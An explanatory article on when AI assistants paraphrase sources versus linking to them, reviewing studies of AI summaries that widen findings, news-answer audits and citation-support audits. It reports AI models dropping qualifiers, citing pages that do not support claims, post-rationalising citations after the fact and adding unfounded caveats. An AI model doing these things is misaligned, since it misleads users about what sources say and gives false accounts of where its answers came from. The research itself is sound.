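# When an AI assistant should paraphrase a source and when it should send the user to it

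## What is the choice between paraphrasing a source and pointing to it?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Many assistants can search the web or a private collection of documents before they respond. When an assistant finds a relevant document, it can paraphrase it, which means restating the content in its own words, with or without a citation. A summary is a shortened paraphrase. The assistant can also quote the document's exact words, or give a pointer, which sends the user to the document by link or name instead of restating its content. Many answers combine these methods.

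A paraphrase saves the user time and often makes a hard text easier to follow. But the user then relies on the assistant's interpretation of the source, which can change the meaning without the user noticing.

### From ranked links to written answers

For a long time, web search mostly pointed users to sources. A search engine indexed pages, retrieved candidates for each query and ranked them. As Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe it in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Google chose which pages to show, and users chose what to read and whom to trust. But Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Rethinking Search* that a ranked list puts "a rather significant cognitive burden" on people who only want an answer.

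Search companies began putting answers on the results page. In January 2014 Google introduced featured snippets, which show an extract from a web page in a box above the ordinary links. It also built knowledge panels, which show facts from a database. These work for a birth date but not for anything that needs nuance.

Language models then made it possible to write an answer instead of extracting one. The early models could not cite anything. Metzler and colleagues proposed a model that would write a single answer from many documents and reference its evidence, an idea that other search researchers disputed. In the same year, OpenAI trained WebGPT to browse and cite. Written answers have since become ordinary. Google's AI Overviews, summaries with source links that appear on many of its results pages, expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. *Analyzing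 the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found that all nine assistants it examined in July 2025 placed references inside the text of their answers.

Google is still changing the links in its AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) covers a set of changes that Google announced in May 2026. But a link under a written answer supports something the user has already read, whereas a link in a list of results sends the user to a website.

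### Six responses to one question

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant whether it is fine to take two tablets of a medicine a day. The assistant has the medicine's leaflet, which contains the sentence "Adults with normal kidney function may take up to two tablets a day for no more than seven days." The assistant could respond in any of six ways.

| Response | What the user receives | What it keeps | What it loses |
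|---|---|---|---|
| Bare link | A link to the leaflet | Every word, in its setting | Any answer; the user has to find the sentence |
| Link with a description | "The leaflet gives the daily limit and the people it applies to," with a link | Every word, and a hint that there are conditions | A yes or no |
| Quotation | The sentence from the leaflet, word for word | All the conditions in that sentence | The text around it, and any help with "normal kidney function" |
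| Quotation with explanation | The same sentence, then: "So two a day is within the limit for an adult whose kidneys work normally, for a week at most" | The conditions and a usable answer | Brevity, and the text around the sentence |
| Cited paraphrase | "Yes, two a day is fine," with a link | A quick answer and a way back to the leaflet | The kidney condition and the seven-day limit, unless the user opens the link |
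| Uncited answer | "Yes, two a day is fine" | A quick answer | Both conditions, and any sign of where the answer came from |

The last two rows show the loss of qualifiers, which are words or clauses that limit a claim, for example by specifying its population, conditions, dose, date or degree of certainty. The leaflet's sentence limits the dose to adults, to people with normal kidney function and to seven days, and the user has mentioned none of these. "Two a day is fine" does no harm to a healthy adult on the second day of treatment, but it is bad advice for someone with kidney disease or someone in the third week.

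A good paraphrase can keep all of the source's conditions, as in "Yes, if you are an adult with normal kidney function, and for no more than seven days." But the user cannot tell a careful paraphrase from a careless one just by reading it, because both are confidently worded and followed by a link. A passage link, which opens the source at the relevant passage, makes it easier to compare the paraphrase with the source, but the user still has to do the comparison.

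Quoting a source can also mislead the user as badly as any paraphrase, for example if the assistant quotes only the words "may take up to two tablets a day". *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022), a study of summaries made entirely of copied sentences, describes how they can mislead when a copied "that" refers to the wrong thing because the sentence before it is missing, or when a biased selection leaves a false impression.

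Google admitted in a 2018 blog post that its search snippet for how the Romans told time at night was about sundials. The page it came from explained that the Romans used water clocks at night, so a user who followed the link would have found the answer. Searches for whether reptiles are good pets and whether they are bad pets returned contradictory snippets, because the system favoured pages that matched the slant of the question.

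### Faithfulness, correctness and provenance

Faithfulness is agreement between the assistant's account of a source and the source's content, whether or not the source is right. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, ...", where P is the source passage and the assistant's statement follows. They deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

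New wording does not make a paraphrase unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an AI judge to permit stylistic paraphrase and to reject a sentence only if it contains a claim that the source neither directly supports nor trivially entails. Omissions are harder to score. *HumaniBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models, does not penalise the omission of a minor detail, but it does penalise an omission that misrepresents the source. Under that rule, "two a day is fine" is unfaithful to the leaflet, even though it invents nothing.

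Correctness is agreement between the answer and the facts. Researchers often call it factuality, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses separate terms for consistency with the source and consistency with the world. Provenance is the record of who made a statement, where, when and on what basis. The purpose of such a record, according to *PROV-Overview* (2013) from the web standards body W3C, is to let people assess quality and reliability.

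A paraphrase can be faithful and still incorrect if the source is wrong. For example, if the leaflet had been misprinted with "two" where the regulator approved one, an assistant that faithfully paraphrased it would report the wrong number. A summary can also add a correct detail that isn't in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested a model on a news article about London's mayoral election that did not mention the year. The model's summary correctly dated the election to 2016 but got the candidate's surname wrong.

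Some cases are borderline. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites an article saying that the golfer Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket in 1986. A model's summary credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. That is true, but only a reader who knows what the jacket means can get it from the article. About 9% of the model-written sentences in the paper's collection needed outside knowledge of this kind.

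A correct answer can also come with a useless citation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine an assistant that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's night-life. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats this gap between a correct answer and its citations as something to measure separately.

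The split between faithfulness and provenance is harder to see. Suppose the cited document does name Berlin as the capital, but the model produced "Berlin" from its training and only then matched it to a document. The answer agrees with the source. The citation nevertheless gives a false history of the answer, because the document played no part in it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. (They use "citation faithfulness" for the stricter condition that the document really did influence the answer.)

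### How an assistant produces a cited answer

Most answers that cite sources come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and the model then writes an answer from them. Errors can enter at either step.

According to Google's developer documentation, the Gemini model first determines whether a search could improve the answer, then generates one or more search queries. Google's guide for website owners calls the use of several related queries "query fan-out". A request about a lawn full of weeds might become "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". These queries paraphrase the user's request before the assistant has found any source. If the user of the leaflet mentioned a kidney problem three messages ago and the query is only "maximum daily dose", the query omits the fact that determines the answer.

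*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to study errors. The system cuts documents into chunks, then retrieves the chunks most similar to the query. Cutting up the documents causes some errors itself. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the chunk with the answer because that chunk said "the country" instead of naming the Philippines.

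A second model then ranks the retrieved chunks and passes on only the best, so the system can lose evidence it has already found. In one test, the question was which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search retrieved the chunk with an eight-year sentence, but that chunk ranked below the cut-off, and the system named the defendant with four years. Passing on more text may not fix this. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that better retrieval does not reliably lead to better answers, and suggests that extra text can make the answer harder to write.

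A model may have the right passage and still misreport it when writing its answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traces some of these failures to shallow use of the evidence inside the model. The error can be a single word. Xu and colleagues recorded an AI Overview that described Artemis II as a crewed mission that "orbits the Moon", while the cited pages described it looping around the Moon without entering orbit. A model can also treat missing information as a negative answer. When Leung and colleagues asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018, the retrieved text did not cover fundraising, but the model replied that the company had raised none.

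The last step is citation, which some systems do while writing the answer. Others finish the answer and then search for documents to support it, so their citations cannot show how the answer arose. In Google's format, each citation links a passage of the answer to a web address. The sample answer, about the Euro 2024 football final, attaches one link to a sentence that gives the winner, the loser and the score. A reader cannot tell from the link alone whether the page supports all three.

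Leung and colleagues also counted where errors began. Their system gave wrong answers to 27% of about 3,100 English questions on finance, law and medicine. They checked 377 of the wrong answers by hand and assigned each to the earliest step at fault: 43% to retrieval, 25% to writing, 20% to cutting documents into chunks and 12% to ranking. The system was from 2025 and deliberately untuned, so the shares will differ in other systems. When the researchers changed how it cut documents and let more chunks through, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors at the writing step did not fall, according to their automatic classification, which often disagreed with the hand labels.

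Pointing the user to a source avoids the writing step and can sometimes help them recover from errors in earlier steps. In one failure that Leung and colleagues describe, the system found the right document about a travel company's new booking platform but cut the sentence that named it, so it answered that the platform "is not specified". A link would have put the user one line away from the name. If the search misses the right document, a link leads to the wrong page, but the user has a chance to notice.

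### The trade-off

*The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) names the problem. Users appear to prefer direct answers, but this preference has greater drawbacks than one might expect. The preference is reasonable. Google defended its snippets by arguing that a list of ten links works less well on phones and in voice searches, and someone holding a packet of tablets may want one sentence. A pointer also helps only if the user opens the source, finds the passage and understands it, and even a careful reader may not understand a leaflet full of medical terms.

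A bare link preserves the seven-day limit exactly but doesn't help a user who never opens it. The paraphrase "Two a day is fine" reaches everyone who asks, including a user with kidney disease, for whom it may be unsafe. Which failure is worse depends on how often assistants drop important qualifiers and how often people open links.

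## How do AI summaries change what a source says?

Two large projects from 2025 measured how far AI models depart from their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, reports how journalists scored assistants' answers to questions about the news.

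### Eight kinds of distortion

The examples below come from those two projects. Some of the sentences are shortened.

| Distortion | Source | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | Dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" | "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" |
| Widened population | Disinformation had "strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
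| Past finding turned into a present general truth | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase the occurrence of premature atrial contractions" |
| Finding turned into advice | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention" | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |
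| Opinion reported as fact | A Czech politician praises NATO in an interview | "Membership in the alliance provides the best security guarantees in modern history" |
| Outdated content given as current | A BBC article from 2006 about a bird flu vaccine trial | "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" (written in 2025) |
| Omission | The dulaglutide trial found no effect on body mass index | The sentence in the first row does not mention this |
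| Blending of two sources | Justin Trudeau: "It's a very stupid thing to do." News outlets: Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war | Trudeau called the measures a "stupid trade war", in quotation marks |

One sentence can contain several of these changes. The dulaglutide sentence omits the dose and the 26 weeks, switches to the present tense and adds the word "safe", which is not in the trial's quoted conclusion. The bad paraphrase of the medicine leaflet, "Two a day is fine", drops a qualifier and covers more people than the leaflet does.

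The kinds also differ in how much harm they do. The change of tense in the coffee example would harm few readers. But one summary that Peters and Chin-Yee list as a change of tense also turns an association into a cause. In the abstract, each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". To someone deciding how to live, that difference matters far more than the tense.

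AI summaries can present satire as fact, just as they can opinion. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of the broadcaster's own comedy segments without saying it was comedy.

### How often summaries widen scientific findings

Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Ten models summarised some or all of them, and a few of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two coders then labelled the conclusions of every text, original or summary, as "generalised" or "restricted". A text counted as generalised if its results included any of the following:

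- a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most" (for example, "parental warmth is protective")
- a finding in the present tense
- a recommendation to do something.

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written the summaries, and largely agreed with the first two. The researchers assessed only whether each summary went further than the original, not whether the original claims were justified.

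The table shows how many texts out of 100 contained a generalised conclusion. All the texts are medical abstracts or summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
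| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

In the paper's best-known result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Those percentages come from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already generalised from each model's count. Counting only the summaries that widened a restricted abstract gives nearly the same range, 29 to 73%. Summaries narrower than their source were rare in these three models, at 3% or less.

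Asking for accuracy made most models worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. A prompt telling the model not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They tried only one wording of the request, so another might work better. A user who asks DeepSeek to be careful has no reason to suspect that the request could make the summary less accurate.

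Models differed greatly, and newer ones often overgeneralised more. LLaMA 3.3 widened the conclusions of far more abstracts than LLaMA 2 did, and ChatGPT-4o widened more than GPT-3.5. The paper recommends Claude because summaries from its three versions did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and the paper lists it as a model that overgeneralises.

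#### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts. These human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion compared with the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean that generalised conclusions were five times as common in the AI summaries. For example, if 40% of the human summaries had been generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries were.

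The ratio also averages over very different models. It was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude or LLaMA. The human writers set a high standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so an assistant's summary might compare more favorably with a press release.

Peters and Chin-Yee contrast their result with that of Van Veen and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that the best adapted models wrote more complete and correct clinical summaries than people did. The two findings are compatible because a summary can contain every important fact and still state the conclusion too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not count missing facts, such as side effects, when they coded the summaries.

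#### How far the result extends

The models widened conclusions mostly when summarising medical abstracts. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, which left little to widen. Four older models summarised both sets after a plain request. Subtracting their medical counts from their totals leaves between 83 and 91 generalised summaries of the science abstracts, about the same as the originals. The medical abstracts came from top journals, which tend to report results in the past tense and specify who took part. A paraphrase therefore seems to lose the most when the source is most precise. Some doctors already read model-written summaries of new trials in a newsletter described in *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026).

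The study's coding was also strict. One listed example of overgeneralisation is a DeepSeek summary that changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" but still limited the claim to adults with obesity. Many readers would accept that as a fair summary. In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch examined the study's definition of overgeneralisation and called the study careful, but advised taking its conclusions "with a grain of salt".

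The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on models from late 2026. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) deals with the related problem of how models change a text's degree of certainty when they rewrite it. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) provides some evidence of the opposite error. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models added unfounded caveats when they rewrote paragraphs from research papers. Rewriting a paper for publication is a different task from answering a member of the public, so this does not show that the older problem has gone away. But unfounded caveats are also unfaithful to the source, and when an assistant hedges everything, the qualifiers that matter are harder to notice.

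### How readers take a general statement

Dropping a qualifier does more harm if readers then take the claim to apply to everyone. A generic sentence such as "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could refer to some, most or all people. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how different groups interpret such sentences. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote three versions of each: a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). 192 people without a graduate degree and 240 with one, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers, rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

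Generics scored about a third of a point higher for breadth than past-tense versions on the five-point scale. Psychologists scored the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers scored them 0.48 lower. The study's researchers had expected laypeople to interpret the generics most broadly, but the models' scores were higher, with ChatGPT-5 0.25 points above laypeople and DeepSeek 0.53 above. The gap was wider for credibility, where ChatGPT-5 scored the generics more than a point higher than laypeople did.

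These differences could compound. For example, a scientist might write a sentence with the limits of the study in mind, a model remove those limits, and a lay reader interpret the shorter sentence more broadly than the scientist would. The study does not show that this happens in practice, because it collected survey answers rather than summaries, and 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 people.

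The participants also chose the wording that would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's. Past-tense sentences scored slightly higher for credibility than generics, so an assistant can keep the past tense without sounding less credible.

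### Errors in answers about the news

For the EBU and BBC project, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists scored 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

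Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links and links that did not support the answer. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%.

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Nearly all of that gap came from sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue. Gemini often attributed a claim to a broadcaster, using phrases such as "according to", but linked to a different outlet or gave no link. The researchers suspect that their request to use a particular broadcaster's reporting prompted this, so the sourcing figure may be too high for ordinary use. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18 to 22%.

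The 45% figure is a poor measure of distortion because it includes answers whose only fault was a missing link. The report's appendix has a closer measure. In 288 answers, about 11% of the total, journalists found that the assistant had cited an article from their own organisation and reproduced it with a significant inaccuracy. The nearest measure of omissions is missing context, which was a significant problem in 23% of Copilot's answers and 10 to 13% of the other assistants'.

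Direct quotations also had significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. For example, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she said "savage pay cuts".

Some questions were much harder than others. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants struggled with facts that had changed and with stories that mixed claims from several parties. They also misstated laws. Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the ban covered their sale and supply.

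The broadcasters were judging the use of their own work, and they want regulators to act on the results. But they defined the scores in advance and checked every significant issue their journalists reported.

#### Change over time

The BBC had run a smaller test on the same four assistants in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers, and the method changed. The second round had fewer questions about breaking news, which probably made it easier. But it used only free versions, which probably made it harder, since the first had used paid versions of at least three of the assistants.

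The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the first round to 0.5% in the second. A refusal cannot misreport a source, so some of the remaining errors may come from questions that an assistant would previously have refused.

The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July 2026 event, still gave the October 2025 figures. Those figures come from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well out of date.

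The closest thing to an update is a 2026 test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the models answered many of the questions reliably. But they sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. At least two problems seen in the 2025 models, outdated content and widened populations, therefore persisted in 2026.

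### Why models widen claims

Scientists often state their own results too broadly, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to do the same from their training text. But as Peters says in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, many of the original texts didn't contain such broad claims, and the models added them when summarising. Training text also can't easily explain why models differ, since the companies presumably train on much of the same material. Claude 2's summaries made claims no broader than those in the medical abstracts, while LLaMA 3.3's made broader claims than most of the abstracts did.

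The source texts may themselves be losing qualifiers. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. It calls this consistent with AI-assisted writing but does not extend the claim to other fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) raises the possibility that models widen claims because they rely on abstracts. That can explain only part of the problem, because models also widened the claims of full articles.

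Another explanation is that the people who rate answers during training may prefer answers that sound confident and apply to everyone, so the model learns to write that way. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which this kind of training made models overconfident or worse at hedging. Their own evidence is weaker. They expected a model still in development to overgeneralise less, and ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview, did so, but one model could differ from the others for many reasons. In the later study, ChatGPT-5 often favoured the generic, explaining that it was the easiest wording for non-experts. This fits the theory, but a model's account of its choice is weak evidence of what caused it. Some graders also reward caution. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* reports that AI reviewers lowered the overall scores of 144 rewrites by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale when the unfounded caveats were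 deleted.

Length limits are a good explanation for omissions and for some lost qualifiers, because a summary has to leave something out. They do not explain the change from "reduced" to "reduces", which saves no space, or the addition of "safe" to the dulaglutide sentence. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to be brief, but their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

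The factor with the most direct support is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The finding comes from 400 summaries by older models, and the study does not explain it. Most people who use an assistant through its website or app cannot change the setting.

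Some distortions in news answers have a simpler cause in the retrieval step. An assistant that finds a 2006 article on bird flu and overlooks its date can copy every word correctly and still mislead the user.

### Summaries of summaries

An assistant often works from a text that is already a summary, such as a news story about a press release about a study. Each retelling can add its own changes. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) tested this with people, who summarised medical papers in chains where each person saw only the previous summary. Compared with a control group, the chains did most damage to the studies' outcomes and conclusions, and less to side details such as duration. Less important information also often moved to the front as the summaries got further from the paper.

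*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) ran a similar test on language models, mainly with translation. A model translated an English document into one or more other languages and back, then repeated this with the result. Errors built up over the rounds. A lower temperature and stricter instructions reduced them but did not remove them. Unlike a translation, a summary is meant to leave things out, so chains of AI summaries could well lose more, but this experiment does not measure how much.

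Assistants' answers already contain chains of this kind. In the answer about Elon Musk, Gemini took a claim about his appeal to extremists from a Wikipedia page. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Gemini presented the claim as fact and didn't link to the Wikipedia page. Even with that link, the user would have reached another paraphrase and would have had to pay to check the claim against the article.

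## Do the cited pages support the answer?

Users may assume that the page linked after a sentence supports it. Researchers test whether cited pages support an answer by splitting the answer into statements and looking for each one on those pages.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. In the invented answer below, an assistant writes four sentences about the medicine from the earlier example.

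| Sentence | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Adults with normal kidney function may take up to two tablets a day." | Leaflet | Yes |
| "They should stop after seven days." | Leaflet, regulator's page | Yes, from both |
| "The tablets are safe with alcohol." | Pharmacy page | No, the page does not mention alcohol |
| "They start to work within an hour." | None | None |

Three of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 75%. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. The assistant could raise its precision to 100% by deleting the pharmacy link, but the claim about alcohol would still be unsupported. Neither number measures whether the claims are true, and the tablets may well work within an hour.

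Definitions of support also vary. The scoring instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, accept a citation if it supports "some key points" of a statement, so a page that confirmed half a sentence would pass.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the first large audit, is now mainly of historical interest. It tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, according to Stanford HAI. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentences. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of the field, still treats these figures as a benchmark for that period. YouChat's results show why both measures are necessary, since 64% of its citations supported their sentences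 but only 11% of its sentences had full support.

### Two audits of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and saved the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into single-fact claims and to compare 98,020 of these with the text of the cited pages. 11.0% of the claims lacked support:

- For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but the cited pages named only other sellers.
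- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, for example about whether the film *Good Grief* came out in 2023 or 2024.

The problems were unevenly spread. About 42% of overviews had support for every claim, while just under 3% had support for fewer than half.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower than 11%. The researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, and many of the claims they counted as unsupported came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Forecasts on weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers' software read them.

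However, the researchers counted vague support as support. One overview gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars, but a cited page listed that time for the 2025 ceremony. If only clear support counts, 15.4% of claims are unsupported.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) reports a much worse result from an audit of health questions. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with grading criteria written by physicians. An automatic verifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The verifier was stricter than human raters, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% confidence interval 45 to 69%).

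A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, which count as unsupported under citation recall. By that measure, only about 40% of the statements that needed support and could be checked had it.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages. A parent who saw links beside the instruction would have had no reason to suspect that the cited pages didn't support it.

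Overviews were more likely to have no citations when a bad answer could do more harm. This was true of 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Question length explains part of this difference, since the shares were 7.5% and 4.3% among single questions of 44 words or fewer. For chat assistants, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found no citations in 11.6% of answers about health from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, compared with 5.7% of answers about politics.

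### Why the two results differ so much

Both audits studied the same Google product within six months of each other, but they measured different things. One found that 11% of claims were unsupported, and the other found that about 43% of cited statements were unsupported.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Health questions averaging 44 words |
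| Unit checked | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages searched for support | Every page the overview cited | Only the pages cited for that statement |
| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast, a general language model | HallOumi, a model built to check claims |
| Share without support | 11.0% | 43.3% (52.9% before correction) |

Which pages an audit checks probably matters a great deal. The typical overview in the Xu audit cited eight pages. If a fact was on the third page but the link beside it led to the fifth, Xu and colleagues would count it as supported and Agnoli and colleagues would not. The 11% figure therefore describes how often an overview goes beyond its sources as a whole, while the 43% figure is closer to what a user finds after clicking the link beside a sentence. Neither audit shows how many of the failures in the health study were true statements with the wrong link.

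The type of question matters too, though health alone does not explain the gap. In the Xu audit, health claims were supported more often than those on any other topic (94.8%), although only 74 overviews were about health. Question length does not explain much either, since support rose only from 47.1% to 49.9% when Agnoli and colleagues looked at short questions alone. They suspect that their questions were more complex than those in other audits, and point to an earlier test, reported by the *New York Times*, in which the same verifier found support for 67% of statements in AI Overviews.

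The verifiers also had different standards. Of 100 statements from the health study, human checkers found support for 67 and HallOumi for 54. Grok could count a statement as supported even if a reader would have to infer the support. A support rate for AI Overviews therefore means little unless the reader knows how support was judged.

### Chat assistants and deep-research tools

A deep-research tool searches the web many times and then writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), at the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models in this role on 130 research questions. Their paper, *Cited but Not Verified*, describes three checks for each citation: whether the link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

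For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the share that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who checks only that a link opens a page about the right subject would therefore miss most of the bad citations.

More searching made the citations less reliable. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations passing the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers think too much information overloaded the models, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

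These scores may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to support. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

Other tests of deep-research tools give very different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, built from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The paper itself deals with cited web addresses that do not exist, which are easier for a user to notice than real pages that lack the claim.

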